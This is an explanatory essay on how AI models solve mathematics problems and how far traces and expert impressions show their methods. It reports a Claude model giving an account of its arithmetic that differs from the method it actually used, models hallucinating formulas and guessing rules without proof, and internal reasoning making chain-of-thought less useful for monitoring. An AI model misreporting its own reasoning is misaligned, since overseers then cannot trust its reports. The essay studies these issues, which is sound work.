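When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method is correct, but the researchers had found a different one inside the network. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, while training shaped its actual method separately. Claude explained its one-word answer only after giving it, so this isn't an example of unfaithful reasoning written before an answer. It does show that a model can fluently describe a correct method that isn't the one it used, even for a two-digit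 sum.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside sums in a familiar format. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model worked out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

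Claude can also use the result of a lookup as an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, it got 9 without writing it down, then used it to reach 27. This resembles stepwise inference, even though each step is a lookup. "Retrieving a stored solution" describes the process poorly, because the same parts of the network are used for many different problems.

These are selected successes, however. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the network was doing. They traced the pathways in a simplified, inexact copy of the model, built from 30 million features, and then tested the main steps by intervening in Claude itself.

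### Tracing answers to training documents

Another way to tell stored answers from general methods is to look at what a model learned them from. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. A document's influence can be measured directly by removing it, retraining the model and seeing how the probability of the model's answer changes. Repeating this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so they estimated the change with a mathematical approximation called an influence function.

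They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions were easy, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points. For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer:

| Questions | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
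| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show a method instead. Those for slope questions included code and textbook problems containing the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Such a document was among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed. This pattern was mostly absent among factual questions and among control questions that looked similar to the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning.

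The main weakness is that Ruis and colleagues could search only a sample of the training data, so documents with the answers might be in the rest. They think this unlikely, because even in the sample, some documents contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and those documents didn't rank among the most influential. They also left out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions.

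Ruis and colleagues describe the models' approach as "unlike retrieval". That is right if retrieval means looking up stored solutions, but the models could still be using templates, such as putting new numbers into the slope formula, or doing what Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval.

### Longer problems

Most work on multi-step problems still uses short ones. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) proposes that models solve school word problems in four internal stages: they strip away the story, choose the operations, insert the numbers and calculate. Each stage can fail separately. If this is right, a model that subtracts Oliver's five small kiwis has chosen the wrong operation, even if its arithmetic is correct.

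Research on networks' internals has not settled whether models use the steps they write to calculate their answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reviews mixed evidence. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) sets out a test for long multiplication, in which a model writes two partial products and adds them. The experimenters corrupt a partial product and check whether the final answer changes to match. They also examine whether the model relies mainly on the partial products when it adds them.

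*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines models trained to reason in hidden activity instead of words. It tests them only on artificial problems in modular arithmetic, where the experimenters know every correct intermediate value. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary work on a better "lens" for ordinary models, a tool that translates activity in the middle of a network into words. The new lens more reliably reveals the intermediate values that a model uses, such as the 9 in (4 + 5) × 3.

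Nobody has a full account of how a frontier model finds a research proof. The methods used to explain how a model adds 36 and 59 trace the causes of a single output token. A long proof search may take many thousands of tokens, each of which can depend on everything before it. The most important steps may also be choices of strategy that no single token expresses.

The leading groups have also moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic over the previous year, towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

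Cammarata is more optimistic about the larger goal. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a working hypothesis from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron responses in Qwen3-32B have one main function. He argues that researchers can therefore study a network's own neurons directly, without first building a simplified copy. Even if he is right, researchers would also need to know how the neurons' responses combine, just as Nanda and colleagues could explain their network's answers only once they knew how the five frequencies combined.

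Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. As models do more of their reasoning internally, even a complete and unedited trace will show less about how they reached a proof.

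## What mathematicians saw when they read a model's reasoning

Nobody can yet follow a long proof search inside a network, but mathematicians can read the trace, the text a model writes as it works. They often judge from a few pages of working whether a student has understood a problem, so their opinions of models' traces seem like useful evidence. But they have rarely had the chance to form such opinions, because companies keep the raw traces of their strongest models private.

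In 2025 OpenAI made an exception and gave Epoch AI 29 raw traces that o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model at its highest effort setting, had produced on FrontierMath problems. Epoch asked fourteen mathematicians to analyse them. The model is long obsolete, so their verdicts are now of historical interest.

### Fourteen readers and 29 traces

Thirteen of the 29 traces ended in the right answer. The mathematicians all agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. On about 66% of the traces, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing up relevant results. It often did this even when a problem's author had deliberately disguised the required techniques. Epoch concluded that the model was not relying on memory alone. That is a reasonable argument against the view that the model was retrieving stored solutions, but a model that recognises a disguised problem and applies the standard theorem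 may still be using a template.

Most of the readers noticed that the reasoning was informal. One called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" and credited it with a mathematician's curiosity because it looked for quick experiments that would help it understand the problem. Its language was imprecise and it overlooked special cases, but it did not avoid tedious work and wrote code when needed.

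The informality carried over into some of the answers. In one trace the model spotted a pattern, guessed a correct general rule and used it to get the answer, but the reader complained that the model "does not even attempt to prove that conjecture". Epoch calls this "cheesing", and it still earns full marks on FrontierMath. It is risky because a pattern can hold for several cases and then fail. If you mark n points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the lines can cut the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n from 1 to 5, but for six points the maximum is 31, not 32. A substantial minority of the model's correct answers involved some cheesing.

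Around 75% of the traces contained hallucinations, or made-up details. Typically the model got a term or formula wrong. One mathematician noticed that it would name a formula and then write "(…)" in place of the parts it couldn't reproduce. It also tried to fetch information from web addresses that didn't exist. If 75% means 22 of the 29 traces, only seven had no hallucinations, so at least six of the 13 correct answers came from traces with hallucinations.

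The readers judged only about 18% of the wrong answers to be very close to correct. In one of these, on partitions (ways of writing a number as a sum), the model needed only to add up results it already had, and the problem's author wrote, "I am so impressed by this."

The most serious complaint was that the model lacked creativity. One mathematician compared it to a keen graduate student who can name many results and authors but is "mostly regurgitating" them. A combinatorics specialist saw it try a few ideas it tended to use, then make no real progress once it had tried them all. A third suggested that AI would find an Olympiad problem for 13-year-olds harder than counting the points on a complicated curve over a large finite field, because the Olympiad problem needs a new idea.

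The mathematicians disagreed about whether the model reasoned like a human mathematician, and their ratings on a five-point scale varied by reader and by trace. The model explored different approaches as a person might, but it was also very wordy. Sometimes it repeated its final answer many times, stopping only to express doubt and redo the arithmetic. Epoch concedes that people might look just as neurotic if anyone could read all their thoughts.

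### How much the survey supports

The 75% figure is imprecise. If it means 22 of 29 traces, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 88%, and even that range assumes a random sample, which this wasn't. OpenAI itself ran the model on some of FrontierMath's problems, using its own harness. Epoch received only part of the output and doesn't explain how OpenAI chose it.

The choice could make a large difference. Suppose that 60% of successful traces and 90% of failed ones contain hallucinations. If 45% of the traces in a batch succeed, as here, about 77% of all the traces would contain hallucinations. If only 10% succeed, 87% would. The batch's success rate can't be used to estimate how well the model usually performed. OpenAI's results for o3-mini differed from Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a stronger harness, more computation and a different set of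 problems as possible reasons.

Fourteen people sharing 29 traces would read about two each, so someone who describes the model's "favourite ideas" may be generalising from a couple of problems. Some of the answers marked wrong may also have been right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 123 problems in FrontierMath's lower three tiers and 12 in the top tier. Many of those corrections may not have changed the answer, though.

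Epoch also did not check whether the traces faithfully reflected how the model reached its answers, so a reader's report that the model guessed a rule and applied it may be accurate only as a description of the text.

Some of the findings, such as a misquoted formula or a missing proof, hold up well regardless of how OpenAI chose the trace or whether the trace is faithful. The verdict on creativity is weaker because it depends on what a person with the same knowledge would have done. The combinatorics specialist expected "more creative attempts" from a professional, but Epoch did not give professionals the same problems and record their attempts.

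Much of the survey's description no longer fits the best models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the problems in FrontierMath's lower tiers and 38% in its top tier. Scores on the top tier have since risen much further. These scores don't seem to come from leaked solutions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to most of the problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did not do consistently better on those. In the lower tiers it solved 52% of them and 42% of the rest, while in the top tier it solved 25% of them and 55% of the rest.

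Systems that once guessed a rule without proving it now write complete proofs that Lean can check. Mathematicians also use them far more. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

### Does creativity hold the models back?

A model whose main weakness is a lack of creativity should do worst on the problems that demand the most creativity. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* provides data to check this. Google commissioned the evaluation, but Epoch kept editorial control. Deep Think, a version of Gemini that uses a lot of computation on each problem, solved 29% of the problems in FrontierMath's lower tiers and 10% of those in the top tier.

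The people who wrote the lower-tier problems had rated each one from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity it required. Deep Think's success correlated at −0.22 with background, −0.24 with precision and only −0.09 with creativity. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and −1 means a perfect one in which success falls as the rating rises. Epoch found the same general pattern for most of the models it had evaluated.

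All three relationships are weak. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a correlation of −0.22 means that the success rate of a model that solves 29% of the problems falls by about 10 percentage points for each extra point of required background. For creativity, it falls by about 4 percentage points.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the mathematicians who read o3-mini's traces, because a model can do well on "creative" problems without being creative. Epoch's explanation is that a model can use knowledge in place of invention. A problem's author may believe it needs a new idea when someone has already published the technique, and a model trained on that paper doesn't have to invent anything. This fits the comparison with a well-read graduate student.

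A model can also guess a formula instead of finding a clever way to derive it. On one problem about sorting a list, Deep Think usually recalled the formula from a research paper, although it named the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by working out small cases and extrapolating. An author who gave the problem a high creativity rating because it called for a clever derivation would have been rating a step that the model skipped.

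The ratings may be too unreliable to show much. Mathematicians probably disagree more about how creative a problem is than about how much background it needs, and random disagreement pulls a correlation towards zero. If only a quarter of the variation in the creativity ratings reflected real differences between problems, a true correlation of −0.18 would appear as −0.09. With just under 300 problems, the 95% interval around −0.09 is also wide, from about −0.20 to 0.03, so creativity might matter almost as much as background.

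These correlations relate a model's failures to ratings of the problems, not of its reasoning traces. They are a useful check on the claim that creativity is the main obstacle on FrontierMath, but they can't show how the model solved the problems it got right.

Epoch also tried a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad that needs ingenuity but hardly any background. A snail called Turbo has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Each row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column hides more than one. Whenever Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the first row, but he remembers where it was. The task is to find the fewest attempts that guarantee he can cross.

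The surprising answer is three. On his first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he finds the monster in that row. Unless it is at the edge, he can then pass it on the left, step into the square directly below it and walk straight down, because that column can't contain another monster. If the third row's monster blocks his way on the left, it can't also block the right, so his third attempt succeeds. If the second row's monster is at the edge, he needs a different method.

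Deep Think answered "three" in four out of ten runs, but its argument was completely wrong each time. It sent Turbo down two neighbouring columns and then tried to prove that some third attempt must work, without giving one. The problem was public before the model's knowledge cut-off, so the model may have seen the answer in training. Deep Think's trace is hidden, so Epoch could read only the written solutions. An expert can tell from these that the argument doesn't support the answer, but not where the answer came from.

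A single impressive solution is just as hard to interpret. Dan Romik, one of two mathematicians Epoch commissioned to try Deep Think, gave it a problem of his own that he thought required creative leaps. Deep Think failed, but o3-mini, which Epoch's earlier panel had found uncreative, had amazed him by solving the same problem.

### Comparing models with people who think aloud

Epoch's panel judged how humanlike the traces were without human traces to compare them with. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud about 30 problems with 450 traces from 15 open models on the same problems. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 2 on 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards from a goal.

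Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. The most important difference for a reader is that the models' wrong traces remained highly coherent, whereas people's reasoning usually sounded muddled when they got a problem wrong. People's average score for logical coherence, adjusted for length, was 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong. A mathematician who treats muddled reasoning as a warning sign, as a teacher might with a student, will therefore miss some of a model's mistakes. A lack of checking was a better sign of a mistake. The models scored 0.79 for verification in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones.

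This comparison doesn't apply directly to research mathematics, because Li and colleagues chose problems that required no expertise and recruited members of the public. They also point out that people who think aloud leave out steps they find automatic, which could explain part of the difference between the transcripts and the traces.

Systematic labelling can also test readers' impressions of mathematical traces. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) describes an automatic method for labelling each sentence by its role in solving the problem. Marjanovic et al. (2026), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that R1 tends to keep returning to ways of framing a problem that it has already explored. Epoch's panel saw similar loops in o3-mini, so the habit was probably not limited to a few traces.

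Readers seem to be much worse at telling which steps influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 graduates part of a trace on an easy word problem and asked which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would change what the model wrote next. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. A background in science or mathematics didn't help. On traces from Qwen3-32B, one of the two models, they scored 21%, which is worse than guessing.

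In one question, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the model's next sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced this output was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," not the one that gave the distance. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began generating text about what to find first.

This example also shows that the test's main weakness is that deleting a remark like that changes the next sentence but probably not the answer, and the models solved all of these problems anyway. A mathematician reading a proof wants to know which lemma the conclusion depends on, and that may be easier to see than what prompted a particular phrase. Levy and colleagues' result is still a good reason not to assume that one step led to another just because the text flows naturally.

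### The unit distance trace

In May 2026, mathematicians commented on a far more important reasoning trace, from the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified proof and separate reflections by nine mathematicians.

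Arul Shankar, a number theorist, gives the fullest account of the trace. The model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample to the conjecture, which most experts believed, rather than trying to prove it. It moved quickly through a vast number of ideas from many areas of mathematics, whereas o3-mini had tried only a handful of favourite ideas a year earlier. It then reached the crucial idea, in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", and worked towards the proof "quite methodically".

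Shankar infers that the model has some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. The predisposition is hard to establish from one successful trace, because the conjecture is false and only a search for a counterexample could have succeeded. Even if the model looked for one in only a fifth of its runs, every successful trace would show it doing so.

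After checking the proof, OpenAI (2026) tested how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* notes that the model behind the result succeeded only half the time, even with the most computation. At least half of its runs at that level must therefore have pursued a counterexample, which supports Shankar's view more strongly than his reading of the trace does. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warns that the result also leaves out the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

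The trace contains information about the ideas the model considered. One passage includes the argument that the best arrangements of points can always have algebraic coordinates, but perhaps only of enormous complexity, and that this complexity might be a source of counterexamples. The passage also includes the line "Number fields deserve a closer look." Noga Alon had made a similar connection between such geometry problems and number theory. Victor Wang thinks the trace probably also shows the model using earlier papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. This matters for assigning credit, because Wood found that the model's paper did not cite closely related work.

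But even these experts could not always tell why the model made a choice. The model's proof uses a sequence of number systems, each built from the last by extensions of degree three, although extensions of degree two would have been slightly simpler. Alon and colleagues write that the reason is unclear, and the only clue they cite is a line in the trace about possible "nuisances" with degree two.

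Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who leads a group working on automatic theorem proving, considered whether AI might search for ideas much less efficiently than people do. He saw no obvious sign of this in the trace, but added that a lot of "actual thought" might be going on behind each written step. This is a realistic possibility, since networks can work out intermediate results without writing them down. Readers therefore can't tell from the trace whether the line about number fields came from a long hidden comparison with other approaches or was a stock phrase that happened to lead somewhere useful.

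The public has even less evidence, since OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the trace. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, who complains that the company disclosed nothing about its prompts, training data or computing resources.

Shankar doesn't say whether he read the original trace or the summary. If he read the summary, the quick start and methodical finish he describes may come from the editing.

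Reading is therefore a good way to answer some questions about a trace and a poor way to answer others:

| Question | Can an expert answer it by reading? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trace contain errors? | Yes | The expert can check each formula and step |
| Does the argument have gaps? | Yes | An unproved rule or a missing case is visible in the text |
| What knowledge does the model show? | Yes | The trace names theorems and methods, though not where the model learned them |
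| In what order do the ideas appear? | Yes, in a raw trace | An editor may have cut or rearranged a summary |
| What caused the answer? | No | The network may not have used the written steps, and may have used others it didn't write |
| How often does the model reason this way? | No | This takes many runs, including failures, that nobody has selected for their results |

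## How far informal expert judgement can be trusted

A mathematician looking at an AI proof may have to judge whether it is correct, whether it is new, whether it was hard to find, how the system found it, and what such systems will do next. Journalists and companies tend to quote the same experts on all five questions, but a career spent checking proofs gives a lot of practice at judging correctness and almost none at explaining how an AI system found a proof or predicting what such systems will do next.

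Most of what mathematicians have said in public about AI is informal judgement. They chose what to try, knew that a machine had written the answer, and had no scoring rule or comparison group.

### When an expert's intuition is reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting experts' mistakes, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose hunches were remarkably good. They expected to disagree, but reported in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, that they mostly agreed. They trust an expert's intuition when certain signs in the field reliably go with certain outcomes and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

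Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. Experts who make long-term political forecasts meet neither, and a large study found they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists mathematicians among the professions with real expertise, alongside chess masters and livestock judges. But they think expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but bad at spotting fraud. Experts often can't tell where their skill ends, because their confidence depends more on the consistency of the available information than on its quality.

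Applied to the five questions, the two conditions give very different answers:

| Question | Regular patterns? | Quick, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof correct? | Yes, an invalid step is invalid whoever wrote it | Usually, from colleagues, referees and proof assistants |
| Is it new? | Partly, for someone who knows the right literature | Slow, since an overlooked paper may surface years later |
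| Was it hard? | Partly, for people, but AI finds different things hard | Weak, since nobody can rerun history without the proof |
| How did the system find it? | Unclear, since the text may not show the cause | Almost none |
| What will AI do next? | Few, since the systems keep changing | Clear, but it arrives after the systems have changed |

On the fourth question, experience may even do harm. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them. Years of marking students' work may mislead mathematicians in a similar way, because they learn from it to trust orderly reasoning, and models' wrong traces are often orderly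 too.

### Mathematicians disagree about validity

Experts sometimes disagree even about correctness. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who had accepted the argument did not change their minds when shown a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

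Readers can disagree about whether an argument is complete, as in this example. For any power k other than −1, the area under the curve tᵏ between t = 1 and t = x is (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1). As k approaches −1, this expression approaches ln x, so the area under 1/t must be ln x. The conclusion is true, but the argument assumes that the area under the limiting curve equals the limit of the areas, which is false for some families of curves. One reader will call this a routine detail and another a missing step, and pointing it out won't settle the disagreement because both have already seen it.

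Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. At an Oxford seminar, the philosopher Marcus Giaquinto (2016) objected that the data don't rule out an objective standard of proof. Responses to a single argument, possibly chosen because it was borderline, can't show how often mathematicians disagree about ordinary proofs. In *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians were split over one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but agreed strongly about typical proofs. *Rigour and proof* starts from the fact that mathematicians are so good at resolving disputes about validity, and looks for an explanation in how they learn to read and write proofs.

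Mathematicians' judgement of a proof can also depend on who they think wrote it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes interviews in which nine mathematicians judged six arguments, supposedly by colleagues or by undergraduates. Their verdicts on identical arguments depended on the supposed author. This may be reasonable, since a colleague is more likely to be able to fill a gap in their own proof. But a mathematician who knows that a proof came from AI may judge it more harshly or more generously than the text deserves, a problem that blind refereeing avoids.

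### The Berkeley meeting

The best-known expert impressions of a reasoning model come from a meeting in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025. Epoch AI invited about thirty mathematicians to finish writing the hardest tier of FrontierMath. They worked in groups by field and tested problems on OpenAI's o4-mini. Each problem the model could not solve earned its author $7,500.

Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* relies mainly on Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia who was a leader and judge at the meeting. Ono gave the model what he called "a good Ph.D.-level problem" and watched it work for ten minutes. It spent two minutes on the literature, wrote that it would try a simpler "toy" version first, then produced a correct answer. It added that no citation was necessary because it had computed the number itself. "That's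 what a scientist does," Ono said. "That's frightening." He also said colleagues had described such models as "approaching mathematical genius".

Live Science reprinted the Scientific American article under a stronger headline, *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, although the mathematicians did find ten problems that the model couldn't solve. The reprint also has the model answering some of the "world's hardest solvable problems", while Scientific American's page has "field's hardest".

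The most substantial correction came from Asok (2025), who attended the meeting and wrote *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, a blog post with input from five other mathematicians. Asok disputes that the meeting was secret in any dramatic sense, since Epoch had advertised it on social media and the non-disclosure agreement covered only the problems. The participants were also not a cross-section of the profession. They had volunteered because they were interested in AI, and the vast majority came from California.

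Asok also reports weaknesses in the model's mathematics. It got some correct answers by solving a much simpler related problem that happened to have the same answer, and an examiner would have failed a student for doing this. In combinatorics, it applied standard methods well but got stuck on problems that needed several steps and some ingenuity, even when people gave it the right first steps. The geometers saw no aptitude for geometric reasoning, such as drawing a knot diagram and manipulating it.

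Ono described one impressive solution and Asok described many attempts, so their accounts don't directly contradict each other. But Ono called his problem an open question, while Asok explains that every problem needed a definite answer its author could verify. He adds that most participants didn't regard the problems they were writing as research problems. It is unclear in what sense Ono's problem was open.

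Scientific American also reported that the model did in minutes what would take an expert "weeks or months", but it mentions no timed comparison. Before the meeting, Epoch had run a contest comparing eight human teams with a version of o4-mini. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts the human score at about 20–30%, or 35% if a problem counts as solved when at least one team solved it. Scientific American reported that o4-mini solved around 20% of the benchmark's first three tiers. The contest's mix of easy and hard problems differed from the benchmark's, so these numbers are only roughly comparable, but they give little support to headlines about a machine outclassing the experts.

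Two months after the meeting, o4-mini had the best score on the finished tier, at 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). That is about three of the 48 private problems. Epoch had collected problems that such models found difficult, so the score is not a true measure of the model that impressed Ono. His impression came partly from problems that the meeting rejected as too easy, which were not included in the score.

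### Forecasts that failed

When Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, no model could solve 2% of its problems. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who had seen some of the hardest ones, expected them to resist AI for at least several years. His forecast failed within 19 months. Epoch added a harder fourth tier, and in June 2026 Digital Applied (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored about 88% on it.

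Some of the rise may have come from Epoch's corrections to the benchmark, but errors in the problems can't explain such a large rise. Epoch's audit had found errors in 42% of the problems, according to Digital Applied. Professional mathematicians had written these problems and their solutions, so the errors are also a reminder of how often experts make mistakes when nobody checks every step.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. AI systems had solved several of the easier ones, and some people had concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivialities nobody had bothered to try. On 16 April 2026 Bloom responded with a half-joking list of the "Top 10 Erdős Problems", which included the unit distance problem. OpenAI's model solved it about a month later. In the collection by Alon and colleagues, Bloom writes that he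 had expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually, but not so soon.

Bloom was right that mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, and his list wasn't a forecast, but he wrongly inferred that a problem hard for people would also be hard for AI. He later explained that people had missed the construction because finding it required a good mathematician to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worth generalising the original construction to other number systems, and know the relevant parts of class field theory, a branch of number theory. Few people meet all these conditions, but a model that has broad knowledge and can keep working on a problem for a long time does.

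Bloom has since helped to make his sense of difficulty testable. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that he chose the 68 problems in Epoch's Erdős benchmark, for their interest and difficulty, from the 652 still open on his website. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems $300 worth of computation per problem, and they single out only one score, 3% for GPT-6 Astra. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to Epoch AI (2026). Testing whether Bloom can tell what is hard for AI would require comparing that rate with the rate for the 584 problems he left out, allowing for the extra attention that a benchmark attracts.

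Experts' forecasts also differ widely. In March 2026 the Fields medallist Martin Hairer told a student that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). He had seen no plausible example of a language model coming up with a "genuinely new idea". By September, Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, expected AI to become "pretty soon" at least as creative as the most creative living mathematicians.

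The unit distance proof appeared between the two, but it didn't settle their disagreement. Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom, who read the same proof, calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own. There is no agreed test for whether a result is "genuinely new", so Hairer could accept the theorem without giving up his view of language models.

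Some forecasts have done better. In May, Timothy Gowers bet that progress was not about to level off and that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected. By Pagel's count, AI helped to solve thirteen famous open problems in 2026, which fits Gowers's prediction. But with dozens of prominent mathematicians making predictions, some will be right by luck, and Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed this way become overconfident. It takes a long record of scored predictions to tell a forecaster's skill from luck.

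### Clever Hans

The horse Clever Hans is the standard cautionary tale about judging intelligence by watching. In 1904, crowds in Berlin saw him answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, had taught him for years and believed in him. Hans answered strangers' questions even when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out secret signals. A commission that included a vet, a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf examined the horse and found no trick.

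They were right that nobody was cheating. Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. In one test, von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong when nobody did. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner.

Pfungst eventually found the signal. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and raised their heads slightly, and Hans stopped. They did not know they were doing this. Pfungst could then take the horse's place, tapping out numbers that other people were only thinking of.

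A mathematician who chats with a model can give away answers in much the same way. Asking "Are you sure about the third step?" strongly hints that the third step is wrong. If a model always changes its answer when questioned, and the mathematician questions only wrong answers, the model will get every yes-or-no question right by the second attempt without knowing any mathematics. A problem can also contain a cue, like the Berkeley problems whose answers could come from a simpler calculation. More expertise in the wrong subject doesn't help, just as knowing a great deal about horses didn't help the commission when they needed to be watching the people.

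The comparison with Clever Hans fails for unsolved research problems. No questioner knows the answer, as in Pfungst's whispering test, which Hans failed, yet models sometimes solve these problems. Most experts believed the unit distance conjecture, so any unconscious hint from them would have pointed towards proving it, but OpenAI's model disproved it. A model can also write a proof that others can check without knowing anything about its author, whereas Hans could only tap out a number.

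Cues from a questioner can therefore explain some successes in conversation, but not new theorems. This explanation also doesn't settle whether a model that finds a theorem is using templates, approximate retrieval or stepwise inference. Pfungst's method can help answer that question. He learned more by changing one condition than the commission had by watching carefully, and researchers use the same method when they plant mistakes in reasoning traces or change the numbers in a problem.

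### What distorts experts' impressions

Experts mostly see successes, as Melanie Matchett Wood warned after the unit distance result. Burnham asks how many people have tried to get AI to solve Erdős problems, which problems and models they chose, and how much computation they used, but nobody has comprehensive answers. Daniel Litt, another contributor to the collection, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from attempting entire lists of problems and solving some of them. If a system tries 650 problems and solves 2%, it produces 13 proofs. An expert who sees only those 13 could easily think the system solves most of the problems it tries.

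Mathematical training offers limited protection against errors of intuition. In their first study together, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked statisticians and other specialists in research methods, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes for realistic experiments. When the participants relied on intuition, they chose badly and failed to apply rules they knew.

Fluent prose makes weak arguments more convincing. Yang-Hui He, who was also at Berkeley, told Scientific American that o4-mini had "mastered proof by intimidation" because it stated everything so confidently. Asok points out that people do this too. Mathematicians often believe a well-known colleague who announces a solution and mentions the right techniques, and some of these solutions later turn out to be wrong. Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to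 produce a correct one.

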